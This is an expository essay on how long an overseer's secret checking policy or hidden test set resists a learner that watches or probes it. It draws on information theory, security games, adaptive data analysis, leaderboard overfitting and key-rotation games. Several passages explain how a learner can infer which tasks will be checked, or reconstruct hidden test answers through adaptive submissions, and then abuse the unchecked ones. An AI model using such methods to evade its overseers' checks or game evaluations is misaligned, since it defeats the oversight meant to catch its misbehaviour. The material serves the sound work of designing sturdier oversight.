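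Suppose an overseer uses a 40-bit seed to choose which tenth of 10,000 tasks to check, and different seeds give unrelated selections. The seed alone determines whether each task is checked, so each observation reveals 0.469 bits about the seed, the full entropy of an event with a 10% chance. A learner with unlimited computing power can identify the seed after about 40/0.469 ≈ 85 tasks and then predict which of the other 9,915 will be checked.

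A seed needs 80 bits to last for 171 tasks. This gives 2⁸⁰ possible seeds, the square of the original 2⁴⁰. In general, doubling H/λ at constant leakage requires doubling log₂ K, which squares K. The table gives approximate survival times in observations.

| Possible secrets | 1 bit leaked each time | 0.469 bits | 0.1 bits | 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ | 20 | 43 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 40 | 85 | 400 | 4,000 |
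| 2⁸⁰ | 80 | 171 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 2¹⁶⁰ | 160 | 341 | 1,600 | 16,000 |

Halving the leakage has the same effect as squaring the number of possible secrets. Squaring is easy when the secret is a random string, because the string only needs twice as many bits, but when the secret is a choice from a library of 1,000 hand-built tests, it means building 999,000 more.

Leakage is rarely exactly constant. For the secret last digit, the formula gives 3.32/0.469, or about seven tasks, but a learner that sees tasks in numerical order identifies the digit after 5.4 tasks on average, because each unchecked task rules out a digit and makes the next result more informative.

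Leakage per observation can also fall as the learner becomes more certain. Suppose the overseer checks 15% of one half of the tasks and 5% of the other, for an overall rate of 10%, and keeps secret which half it checks more. That secret is a single bit, and the first observation leaks 0.021 bits, which suggests a survival time of 48 tasks. But after 48 tasks, 24 from each half, a learner that guesses the half where it has seen more checks is still wrong about one time in eight.

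The overseer loses its protection well before the learner is certain of the secret, because the learner can profit from a guess that is only probably right. At the running example's payoffs, abusing a task gains the learner 0.5g on average in the lightly checked half and loses it 0.5g in the other, so a learner that is right seven times in eight gains about 0.38g per task it abuses.

### Learning to impersonate

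An overseer may also change its behaviour in response to events, keep private records, and combine its secret with fresh randomness. *Learning to impersonate* (Naor and Rothblum, 2006) bounds the number of observations a learner needs in a setting that allows all three. Alice and Bob share a secret that Alice uses to recognize Bob. Eve watches them and wants to produce messages that Alice would accept as Bob's. She has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how Bob works, including how he and Alice chose the secret, but she doesn't know the secret itself.

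In oversight, Bob is the system that generates the checks, and Eve is the learner. Alice is a hypothetical insider who knows the initial secret but none of the random choices Bob makes later. The learner succeeds if it can estimate the probabilities for the next check about as well as this insider. If the overseer checks each task independently with probability 0.1, the learner succeeds before seeing anything, but it still can't tell which tasks will be checked.

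Naor and Rothblum prove that the learner needs at most

O(log|S| / (ε²δ²))

observations, and that for some systems any learner needs at least

Ω(1/δ + log|S| / ε).

Here |S| is the number of possible initial secrets, so log|S| is the length of the secret in bits. The learner's probability for any event may differ from the insider's by at most ε, and the learner may exceed this error with probability δ. The symbols O and Ω mean "at most" and "at least" up to a constant factor. In the upper bound, the secret's Shannon entropy can replace log|S|.

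The proof of the upper bound rests on a simple observation. If the learner can't predict what is about to happen, it can expect to learn something by watching. At each round, the learner works out how probable each secret is, given everything so far, and what each secret implies about the next check. There are then two possibilities:

- Secrets with a total probability of at least 1 − δ/2 all imply nearly the same thing, within ε. The learner can then stop and use the prediction of any one of them.
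- There is no such group. A substantial share of the probability, at least δ/2, then lies with secrets whose predictions differ from the average prediction by at least ε/2. The next check favours some secrets over others, and the entropy of the secret falls by at least ε²δ/32 bits on average.

The entropy starts at no more than log|S| and can't fall below zero, so the second case can't continue for long. An unusual result can temporarily make the learner less sure of the secret, but Naor and Rothblum show that it is enough for the entropy to fall steadily in expectation. After 64 log|S| / (ε²δ²) rounds, the probability that the learner has not reached the first case is at most δ/2.

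For a 20-bit secret with ε and δ both at 0.1, the upper bound is 12.8 million rounds, while the lower bound is only 210 before its constant factor. Naor and Rothblum suspected that their analysis was loose, and Hirahara and Nanashima's *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023) has since improved the upper bound to O(log|S| / (ε²δ)).

Their proof is also shorter. Suppose the secret is equally likely to be any of |S| possibilities, and the learner predicts with a weighted average of the predictions each possibility implies. This average assigns any sequence of checks at least 1/|S| of the probability that the true secret assigns it. So the learner's predictions can be worse than the insider's by at most log|S| bits, or ln|S| nats, over the entire run. Each round where the learner is off by more than ε uses up at least 2ε² nats of this total on average. The expected number of such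 rounds is therefore at most ln|S| / (2ε²), however long the run is.

For the 20-bit secret and ε = 0.1, this comes to 693 rounds. A learner that picks one of the first 6,930 rounds at random has at most a one-in-ten chance of picking one of those 693. A fixed secret can therefore put the learner at a serious disadvantage to the insider only a limited number of times, and the overseer uses up part of that limit whenever the secret affects the checks in a way the learner couldn't foresee.

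Naor and Rothblum point out that a system might ignore its secret until some fixed round, so watching it for any set period guarantees nothing about the next check. An overseer could likewise hold a hidden test in reserve, but until the test is used it would catch nothing, even though it would also leak nothing.

Hiding the design as well as the secret doesn't help much against this learner. Hirahara and Nanashima showed that a learner can decide when to stop watching without knowing anything about the system, by picking a round at random. Naor and Rothblum had thought that the learner needed to know the system. In Hirahara and Nanashima's analysis, the number of observations grows in proportion to the length of the shortest adequate description of the system and its secret, so an unpublished design counts as extra bits of secret, much as Shannon suggested.

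The 1/δ in the lower bound comes from a system that reveals its secret all at once. In each round, the system outputs the secret if it belongs to a set containing a fraction 2δ of the remaining candidates, and outputs zero otherwise. With δ = 0.05, a learner that has seen only zeros has a 10% chance of seeing the secret in the next round. It can't guarantee being right 95% of the time until the secret appears, which typically takes on the order of 1/δ rounds. A little extra data doesn't make the learner much more reliable here, the way it does in many other learning problems.

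None of these limits account for how much computation the learner needs. Naor and Rothblum show that if one-way functions exist, some simple systems are safe from any efficient learner. *Computational Sample Complexity* (Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, 1997) proves under the same assumption that even when efficient learning is possible, it may take far more observations than a learner with unlimited computation would need.

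### Gradual and hit-or-miss secrets

With some secrets, a learner finds out almost nothing until it guesses the exact answer. Suppose an overseer has 2²⁰ hidden tests, a little over a million, and always uses the same one. If every test is equally likely to be the one used, the secret has 20 bits of entropy. A learner that can prepare for only one test at a time, and learns only whether it got past, needs about 524,000 attempts on average and could need over a million. If each failure also told it whether the right test came earlier or later in a numbered list than the one it prepared for, about 20 attempts would be enough, even though the secret's entropy is the same.

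The difference is in the leakage. The first hit-or-miss attempt reveals only about 0.00002 bits, because it will almost certainly miss. Dividing 20 bits by this figure gives about 978,000 attempts, which is at least the right order of magnitude. But the leakage shrinks as the number of tests grows. Doubling the number of tests takes one extra bit and roughly doubles the survival time, whereas a secret with constant leakage would need twice as many bits to last twice as long.

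Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, studied this kind of guessing, where the only question allowed is whether the secret has one particular value. The best strategy is to try values in order of probability, starting with the likeliest. Massey proved that if the entropy H is at least 2 bits, the average number of guesses is at least

¼ × 2ᴴ + 1.

For 20 bits this is about 262,000, half the true average for equally likely tests.

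Entropy puts no useful upper limit on the average number of guesses. Massey showed that this average can be as large as you like even when the entropy is close to zero, because a tiny chance of a very long search can dominate it. A secret can therefore be easy to guess even when the average is high. For the library with a default test, described earlier, Massey's lower bound on the average is 513 guesses and the true average is about 262,000, yet the first guess succeeds half the time.

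In Naor and Rothblum's theorem, the learner succeeds after a number of observations that grows only with log|S|. This is consistent with hit-or-miss secrets because the learner only has to predict what happens next. Against a million equally likely tests, it can predict "miss" every time and almost always be right without any information about the secret. The halving algorithm does the same and makes at most one mistake.

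So a hit-or-miss secret protects the overseer only if the learner has to find it to succeed, as with a password or the hidden test above, and does little if the learner only has to avoid it. Suppose the overseer secretly picks one task number in a million and checks only that task. The secret could go undiscovered for years, but a learner that ignores it and abuses every task gets caught only about once in a million tasks. In the running example, the overseer has to check a tenth of tasks to make abuse unprofitable. If a fixed secret decides all of those checks, the learner will often see its effects, and each result can leak around half a bit.

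Even when the learner has to find the secret, careless feedback can let it do so one part at a time. If a system answers only "right" or "wrong" to guesses at an eight-letter password, an attacker must try about half of the 209 billion possibilities on average, assuming all are equally likely. If the system also reveals the position of the first wrong letter, the attacker can work out each letter in turn and needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts.

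## Leaks through correlated checks and through probing

An overseer can leak more than it intends, like the password system that reveals the first wrong letter. One visible check can let the learner work out others from the same draw, even if the overseer answers no questions. The leak is often worse when the learner can choose its own questions, for example by repeatedly submitting work to be scored on one hidden test set.

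### Seeing part of a draw

The security games described earlier assumed that an attacker can't see the patrol drawn for the day and exploit it at once. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2018). In their example, two rangers guard four cells of a conservation area in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. The defender wants to protect each cell with a certain probability at each time, and does so by choosing at random among just three patrols. A poacher watches the top-left cell in the morning and strikes in the afternoon.

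If a ranger is in the cell, the defender must be using patrol 3, which leaves two particular cells unguarded in the afternoon. If the cell is empty, the defender is using patrol 1 or patrol 2, and both leave the bottom-left cell unguarded in the afternoon. So the poacher can always find a cell certain to be unguarded. The poacher needs to know which cells each patrol guards and when, but not how often the defender uses each patrol.

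A random choice among three patrols has at most 1.58 bits of entropy, and a learner that glances at one cell can learn up to one bit. A policy with so few configurations is safe only if the overseer has also designed it to withstand a learner that adapts its plan to what it sees.

Xu and colleagues call this problem the curse of correlation and prove that it is unavoidable. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the draw covers target i and 0 if it doesn't, and let k be any target whose coverage is uncertain. Then

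E[Σ H(Xᵢ | Xₖ)] < Σ H(Xᵢ),

where both sums run over every target except k. In words, seeing target k reduces the total uncertainty about the other targets, on average. Learning about k can never increase the average uncertainty about another target, and leaves it unchanged only if the two are independent. But a defender that always uses all its patrols has one fewer for the other targets whenever it covers k, so k can't be independent of all of them.

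The proof therefore depends on the defender using all of a fixed number of patrols. In the running example, the overseer draws each check independently, so the checks are uncorrelated, but the workload varies, with a standard deviation of 30 checks around the average of 1,000.

If the overseer instead makes exactly 1,000 checks and places them at random, the checks are only slightly correlated. Seeing one check lowers the chance of a check on any other task from 0.1 to 999/9,999, or 0.0999. A learner that has counted all 1,000 checks can safely abuse the remaining tasks, but on average only about nine are left. The damage in the ranger example came from using so few patrols.

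### Choosing the policy with the highest entropy

In the remedy that Xu and colleagues propose, the defender first finds the best coverage probabilities as if nothing leaked. It then chooses the policy with the highest Shannon entropy among all those with these probabilities. This choice does not weaken the defense against an attacker who sees nothing, because that attacker's success depends only on how often the defender covers the target it attacks.

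*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) uses a small game to show how much the choice of policy matters. A defender can cover two of four targets. It gets 1 for stopping an attack on target 1 or 2 and −2 for failing, and 2 for stopping an attack on target 3 or 4 and −1 for failing. Without a leak, its best policy covers targets 1 and 2 two thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one third of the time each, for an average payoff of zero. The table compares three policies when the attacker can also see whether one particular target is covered.

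| Policy | Entropy, in bits | No leak | Target 1 visible | Target 2 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs: {1,2} with probability 2/3, {3,4} with 1/3 | 0.92 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Highest entropy with the same coverage | 2.34 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Tailored to a leak at target 1 | 1.44 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.44 |

The pairs policy does badly because an attacker who sees one target can infer the whole draw. The highest-entropy policy uses all six pairs of targets: {1,2} with probability 0.385, {3,4} with probability 0.052, and each of the other four with probability 0.141. The tailored policy, which the 2015 paper proves optimal for a leak at target 1, always covers that target, so seeing it reveals nothing. But if the attacker can see target 2 instead, the tailored policy does worse than the pairs policy.

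The main argument for maximizing entropy is that a defender seldom knows where the leak is, and an attacker can plant false hints to draw patrols away from the target it wants. In simulated games with 20 targets and six patrollers, Xu and colleagues found that the tailored policy did better only when the defender knew exactly which target leaked. The highest-entropy policy did better when the defender had an inaccurate belief about the leak, or when the attacker had convinced the defender of a leak that didn't exist.

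Finding either policy can be hard. The tailored one is NP-hard to compute even when only one target leaks and patrols have no routes to follow, and the exact method worked for only 25 to 30 targets. The highest-entropy policy usually spreads over too many configurations to write down, so a program has to sample from it directly. It can do that efficiently only if it can also efficiently compute a weighted count of the configurations. For patrols that move through space and time, this counting is #P-hard even with two time steps, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

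Some practical cases are much easier. With a small, fixed number of patrollers, a program can count routes one time step at a time, using the totals from the step before. The paper also gives an efficient method for air marshals on round-trip flights. For other cases, it gives a faster heuristic that builds a new random mixture of configurations on each run. In the games without routes, both the highest-entropy method and the heuristic handled 300 targets within two minutes.

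In simulations with two patrollers, nine cells and nine time steps, an attacker saw up to six cells at the first step and struck at the last. The attacker did little better against the highest-entropy policy than one who saw nothing. A conventional policy with the same coverage did worse the more cells the attacker saw. Longer patrols helped the highest-entropy policy, because a patroller's later positions become harder to predict from its starting position. An attacker that could keep watching until just before it struck would presumably gain more.

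For air-marshal games with 100 flights, the conventional method used 53 schedules on average, which gives at most 5.7 bits of entropy. Of 100,000 schedules drawn from the highest-entropy policy, 99,997 were distinct. A policy choosing uniformly among 1.7 billion schedules, which has roughly 31 bits of entropy, would be expected to produce about three repeats among the five billion pairs of draws.

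### Probing a hidden test set

A poacher watching rangers learns only what happens to be visible, but a learner that can submit work and see its score can choose each submission based on earlier scores. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. Each score leaks some information about the hidden test set, which stays the same across submissions.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and the host reports each submission's exact accuracy on it. If people choose all their submissions before seeing any scores, then by Hoeffding's inequality there is at least a 97% chance that a million submissions will all score within three percentage points of their true accuracy.

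A learner that reacts to its scores can do far more damage with far fewer submissions. It might start with 500 lists of random answers, each of which scores 50%, give or take about half a point. It reverses every list that scored below 50%, so that each list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. A majority vote among the lists adds up these small agreements and scores about 57% on the hidden test set, although its true accuracy on new questions is still 50%. With 10,000 random lists, the vote scores about 79%. The learner could also change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls, which reveals every answer in about 10,000 submissions.

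Honest work can cause the same problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst who builds a classifier from 10,000 attributes, none of which is related to the label. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both the training set and the hidden set, then combines the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. With 10,000 examples in each set, the classifier was over 63% accurate on the hidden set, though no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

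### Noise, and the limit of about n² queries

With exact scores, the error from this kind of attack grows roughly as √(m/n) after m submissions to a test set of n examples, so the scores become useless once m is comparable to n. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) showed that adding independent random noise to every answer raises this limit to about n² submissions.

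They used a technique from differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one example barely changes the probability of each possible output. If the learner sees the test set only through the outputs of such an algorithm, its next submission can't depend much on any particular example, so its scores stay close to what a fresh test set would give. The 2015 paper *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* later tightened the analysis and extended it to a wider range of statistics.

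The noise makes the scores less accurate. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) gives the required standard deviation as about √m/n for m submissions and n test examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 test examples, that is 0.01 for 10,000 submissions and 0.1 for a million. For 100 million submissions, or n², it is 1, and the scores become useless because they only run from 0 to 1.

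A rough calculation shows why n² is the natural limit. One example contributes 1/n of an average score. If the noise has size σ, a learner can reduce it to about σ/√m by combining m answers. The noise falls to 1/n when m reaches σ²n², so for constant σ the learner can start to detect individual examples after a number of queries proportional to n².

The limit applies to every efficient defence, not only the one in this calculation. Hardt and Ullman proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries in general. Steinke and Ullman lowered this limit to a constant multiple of n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), which almost matches what noise achieves.

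Both proofs use a technique from watermarking. A film company can give each customer a slightly different copy, so that if several customers mix their copies to make a pirated one, the company can still identify at least one of them. In the attack, each possible example corresponds to a customer, and the examples in the hidden test set correspond to the pirates. In each query, the learner marks every possible example with one of two values and asks for the average over the hidden test set. Accurate answers depend on the marks on the hidden examples, so after enough queries the learner can identify one of them. It then leaves that example out and looks for the next.

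Hardt and Ullman's attack makes about n² queries for each of about n hidden examples, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman's adaptive code finds nearly all of the examples with about n² queries in total. The learner can then ask a question on which the hidden examples are unrepresentative, and the host answers it very inaccurately.

Both results assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The learner uses encryption to hide each query's marks on every example outside the test set. Otherwise, the host could use all the marks to work out an accurate answer that doesn't depend on its own examples. Naor and Rothblum used the same assumption to protect a secret from a learner with limited computing power, but here it works against the overseer.

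A host with unlimited computing power could answer exponentially many queries about data with few enough attributes. But Steinke and Ullman show, without relying on any unproven assumption, that about n² queries defeat even this host if each example has on the order of n² binary attributes.

### An analyst who already knows the answers

These attacks give the learner a large advantage, because it chooses the distribution from which the hidden examples are drawn and can plant encryption keys in them. Nissim and colleagues object that an analyst who knew the distribution completely would have little reason to ask about it. That objection is fair in science, where the analyst wants to learn about the world, but weaker in oversight, where a learner might already know what good work looks like and want only a high score. Even so, few learners get to design the data on which an overseer tests them.

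Nissim and colleagues then split the two roles between algorithms that cannot communicate, one that chooses the distribution and one that asks the queries. They proved that about n² queries still defeat any efficient host, under the stronger assumption that a form of public-key cryptography is secure. In their attack, every example contains the same public key. The analyst learns this key one bit at a time through ordinary queries, then uses it to encrypt the rest of its queries.

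They also proved that any attack of this kind on an efficient host requires public-key cryptography. So without a shared secret between the two roles, no attack with the known structure can defeat a host with unlimited computing power. The n² limit therefore doesn't depend on the analyst's inside knowledge, but it still depends on specially constructed data, so an ordinary test set may last longer.

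### Coarser answers

Noise hides each example's contribution, but a host can also reveal less information. Dwork and colleagues show that if a submission fixed in advance has probability β of getting a misleading score, and all the answers so far fit into k bits, then a submission chosen using those answers has probability at most 2ᵏβ of getting one.

For 10,000 examples and an error of four percentage points, β is about 2⁻⁴⁵. An exact score can take 10,001 values, or 13.3 bits, so this guarantee is worthless after four scores. If the host instead reports only whether a submission's score on the hidden set agrees with its score on public data, and stops answering after the first disagreement, a million submissions can produce only about a million different records, or 20 bits. The chance that any given submission gets a misleading result is then still below one in 30 million.

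Their Thresholdout algorithm combines coarse answers with noise. If the two scores are close, it returns the public one, so the learner finds out only that they agree. Otherwise it returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The number of queries can be exponential in n, as long as there are fewer than about n² disagreements. In the simulation with meaningless attributes, Thresholdout correctly reported the classifier's accuracy as near 50%. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes carried information. But the reported accuracy was off by up to 0.04, and the proof requires wider margins than the experiment used.

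Competitions need a ranking more than a precise score for every entry. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of five percentage points, even a million submissions reveal fewer than 580 bits. For m submissions and n test examples, the error grows at most as (log m / n)^(1/3), and no leaderboard can do better than (log m / n)^(1/2). The worst-case guarantee is loose, allowing an error of about 19 points for a million submissions and 10,000 examples. Blum and Hardt found only a small bias when they attacked the Ladder, while the method used by the competition site Kaggle quickly became inaccurate.

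This protection also hides small improvements from participants, even real ones. The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, also from 2015, shows that the Ladder needs about M/ε³ examples to keep the error below ε when a participant has M accounts. Blum and Hardt offer a variant that avoids the assumption by protecting each place on the leaderboard instead of each participant's score.

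It is less clear how often ordinary participants exploit these leaks. Dwork and colleagues reported in 2014 that final scores on fresh data often revealed significant overfitting in Kaggle competitions. But Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on submissions from a real Kaggle competition with little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's.

### Leaderboards for AI models

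Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, has no fixed test set to reconstruct. Visitors write their own prompts and vote between answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) still found two ways companies could gain from repeated access. It examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

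Some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the best of them will score about two standard errors too high on average by luck, even if the company learns nothing from the scores.

Companies also received very unequal amounts of data from the contests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. To test how training on this data affects performance, they trained a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts.

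*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the Arena. New prompts prevent a company from memorizing the answers, but they still come from the same kinds of visitors, with the same tastes. A company that learns those tastes has learned the overseer's policy, so drawing new prompts from that policy can't remove the company's advantage.

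In April 2025, Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. The best of three equally good versions would still score about 0.85 standard errors too high on average, but readers could adjust for this if every score were public.

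## How often the secret must be redrawn

An overseer can replace a fixed secret before the learner has worked it out. If the new secret is independent of the old one, the learner has to start again. The overseer needs to know how many observations it can allow before each redraw.

### The redraw rule

Suppose the secret starts with H bits of entropy, each observation leaks at most λ bits, and the overseer wants at least s bits to stay hidden. After n observations at least H − nλ bits remain, so the overseer must redraw within

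(H − s) / λ

observations. With H = 40, s = 20 and λ = 0.1, this is 20/0.1 = 200. Keeping 20 bits hidden means that the learner's best guess at the whole secret succeeds about one time in a million.

The rule is valid only with the right measure of entropy. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, define a suitable one, called average min-entropy. For a secret A and an observation B, it is

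H̃∞(A|B) = −log₂ E_b[max_a Pr(A = a | B = b)].

Average min-entropy is the chance that the learner's best guess succeeds, averaged over the possible observations and then converted to bits. In the paper's example, an adversary learns an entire 1,000-bit string half the time and learns nothing about it otherwise. The adversary therefore guesses the string correctly slightly more than half the time, and the average min-entropy is just under one bit. Converting to bits before averaging would give 500 bits, which would wrongly suggest that the string is very safe.

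Dodis and colleagues prove a chain rule for this measure. An observation with at most 2^λ possible values lowers the average min-entropy by at most λ bits. The learner's average chance of success is a sum with one term for each possible observation b, equal to the largest value of Pr(A = a, B = b) over all secrets a. No term can exceed 2^(−H), the probability of the most likely secret, so the sum is at most 2^(λ−H).

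In this rule, λ depends on how many outcomes are possible, so a yes-or-no answer counts as a full bit even if it is nearly always "no". An overseer could reduce λ to 0.1 by releasing one yes-or-no answer for every ten checks, on a fixed schedule. If the learner instead sees whether each task is checked, the 40-bit seed in the earlier example lasts only 20 tasks, although the Shannon leakage is 0.469 bits per task. Rare runs with many checks narrow down the seed far more than a typical run does.

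Using Shannon leakage in the rule can allow far too many observations. Suppose each observation has a one-in-400 chance of revealing the whole 40-bit secret and otherwise reveals nothing. The average leak is 40/400 = 0.1 bits, so the rule would seem to permit 200 observations. After 200 observations, however, there is a 39% chance that the learner has seen the entire secret. The chain rule permits no observations in this case, because a single observation has more than 2⁴⁰ possible values.

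Average min-entropy is an average over possible observations, so some learners will make observations that leave less entropy than the average. Dodis and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the entropy left after a particular observation is no more than log₂(1/δ) bits below the average. To keep 20 bits in 99.9% of cases, an overseer should therefore set s to 30, which means redrawing the secret after 100 observations.

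### When redrawing gains only one bit

When feedback shows only whether a guess hit or missed, the learner gains little information that redrawing the secret would erase. After n guesses, it has either hit the secret on one of them or missed every time, so there are only n + 1 possible records. The guesses therefore leak at most log₂(n + 1) bits in total, and a 40-bit secret keeps at least 20 bits through about a million guesses.

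Suppose the secret is one of K equally likely possibilities. If it stays fixed, the learner tries them one by one and needs (K + 1)/2 guesses on average. If the overseer redraws it after every guess, each guess has a 1/K chance of being right and the average rises to K. When K is large, redrawing roughly doubles the average number of guesses, as one extra bit of entropy would. Redrawing more than once between guesses has no further effect.

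The gain is even smaller against a learner that can make only a few guesses.

| Number of guesses | Chance of success, fixed secret | Chance of success, redrawn after every guess |
|---|---|---|
| K/100 | 1% | 0.995% |
| K/2 | 50% | 39% |
| K | 100% | 63% |

Redrawing the secret helps far more when feedback is gradual. A learner using earlier-or-later hints could find one of 2²⁰ tests in about 20 attempts, but would need about a million on average if the overseer redrew the secret after each attempt.

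### Randomized memory layouts

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) measured how long a hit-or-miss secret lasted in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*. Address-space layout randomization puts parts of a program at random positions in memory when it starts, because many attacks depend on knowing where particular code is. The researchers attacked an Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine. The position they had to find had 16 bits of entropy, or 65,536 possible values, and they broke in after 216 seconds on average.

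Apache replaced each crashed process with one that had the same layout, so the secret stayed fixed and an attacker needed about 32,768 guesses on average. Drawing a new layout after every crash would have doubled that number, and at the same speed the attack would have taken about seven minutes. Shacham and colleagues estimated that a 32-bit system could randomize at most 20 bits without major changes. With a fixed layout, 20 bits would have extended the attack to about an hour.

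They recommended moving to 64-bit machines, which they expected to have at least 40 bits available for randomization. At the speed of their experiment, an average search through 40 bits would take about 115 years. They thought an attack on this scale was unlikely to go unnoticed.

A larger address space helps much less if the program leaks information about its layout. Shacham and colleagues noted that redrawing the layout frequently could still limit the damage from such leaks. *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the layout must be redrawn on 64-bit Linux, against an attacker who starts with one leaked address. In the applications tested, the longest safe interval ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds. Intervals of a few milliseconds would leave more margin but slow the program down.

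Memory randomization is a moving-target defence, which changes a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) argue in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* that the benefits are often much smaller than people expect. One reason, shown by the arithmetic above, is that frequent changes help far more against an attacker who learns gradually than against one who guesses.

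### Regular or random timing

The redraw rule depends on how many observations the learner has made, but an overseer may not know that number or whether the learner already has the secret. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource such as a cryptographic key. Either player can take control at any time, the defender by replacing the key and the attacker by stealing it. A player finds out who was in control only when it moves. Each move carries a fixed penalty, and a player's score is the fraction of time it has control minus its average penalty per unit of time.

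The paper also applies the model to audits of cloud companies. An audit forces the company to meet its contract, but the company can then quietly lower its quality of service.

If the attacker gets no feedback, the defender does best to replace the secret at regular intervals from a random starting point. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that this beats any schedule with the same average rate whose intervals are independent random draws. Random intervals include some long gaps, and much of the time falls within them. If the defender replaces a key exactly every ten days, the key's average age at a random moment is five days. If the intervals follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten days, the average age is ten days.

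Regular timing works badly, however, if the attacker learns when the defender last replaced the key each time it moves. It can then predict every later replacement and steal each new key immediately. Exponentially distributed intervals prevent this, because the chance of a replacement in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was. Knowing the time of the last replacement therefore no longer helps the attacker, and its best strategy is to move at regular intervals or give up.

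Suppose a move costs either player as much as one day of control is worth, and the defender replaces the key every five days on average.

| Defender's timing | Time the defender has control | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly every five days | Almost none | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Exponential intervals | 32% | 0.12 | 0.44 |

In the second case, the attacker's best reply is to steal the key every 4.1 days.

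Exponential timing isn't optimal either, because it sometimes replaces a key that is only minutes old. In simulations, adding a fixed minimum wait before each random interval improved the defender's best score by 15% to 140%, depending on the costs.

The defender can also replace the key so often that stealing it isn't worth the effort. This works well only if replacing a key takes much less effort than stealing one. If it takes a tenth as much, the defender can score about 0.9, but if both take the same effort, deterrence uses up everything the defender gains from control.

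An attacker doesn't need to know the defender's schedule in advance. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) trained a reinforcement learner that began with no information about its opponent. Against a defender with regular timing, it learned to move immediately after each of the defender's moves. Against exponential timing, it learned to move at regular intervals, which was the best it could do.

Regular timing can still be the right choice if replacements are visible and attacks take time. *Mitigating Covert Compromises* (Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, 2013) studies a game in which the attacker notices each replacement at once and then needs a random amount of time to break in again. An attacker that finds attacking worthwhile starts again immediately, so predicting the next replacement gives it no advantage. The defender's best response is to replace the secret at a regular interval, which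 depends on the defender's costs and on how long attacks take, or never to replace it if those costs are too high.

An overseer can replace a hidden test on a regular schedule if it does so openly and the learner needs time to work out each new test. Random timing is more useful if the learner can exploit a new secret immediately but discovers each replacement only by trying the old secret.

Choosing the interval is harder if the overseer doesn't know how long the learner needs. *When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) proposes learning the interval from past compromises. The method starts with long intervals, because a long interval also shows what would have happened with every shorter one. Over T rounds, the extra loss compared with the best fixed interval grows only as log T when there are finitely many intervals to choose from. The method assumes that the defender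 finds out at the end of each interval whether and when an attack succeeded. It is designed for organizations such as large social networks, which can pool data from many similar attacks.

### What redrawing costs

If each secret lasts 200 observations, a run of 10,000 tasks needs 50 secrets. Generating them is easy if each secret is a random string, but if each is a hidden test, a new one may contain errors or miss the abuse it is supposed to catch. If a test catches about 90% of abuse, measuring that rate to within six percentage points takes about 100 known cases of abuse, so validating 50 tests takes about 5,000 trials.

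New tests also make results harder to compare over time. Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly, and the overseer scores it on two different random sets of 1,000 questions. Even if the system has not changed, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If the overseer still has the old version of the system, it can reduce this problem by running that version on the new questions. Keeping some questions in both sets also helps, but those questions continue to leak.

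Changing a working system can disrupt the people who use it. *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection* reports that more than ten years of research on moving-target defence had produced only a few widely adopted methods, most notably the randomization of memory layouts. It suggests that many of the others break things that users and administrators depend on.

An overseer can save work by validating one template and generating many tests from it. But tests from one template resemble each other, so part of what the learner knows about one also applies to the next. *FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) includes this effect in a game where a fraction α of the attacker's progress survives each reset by the defender.

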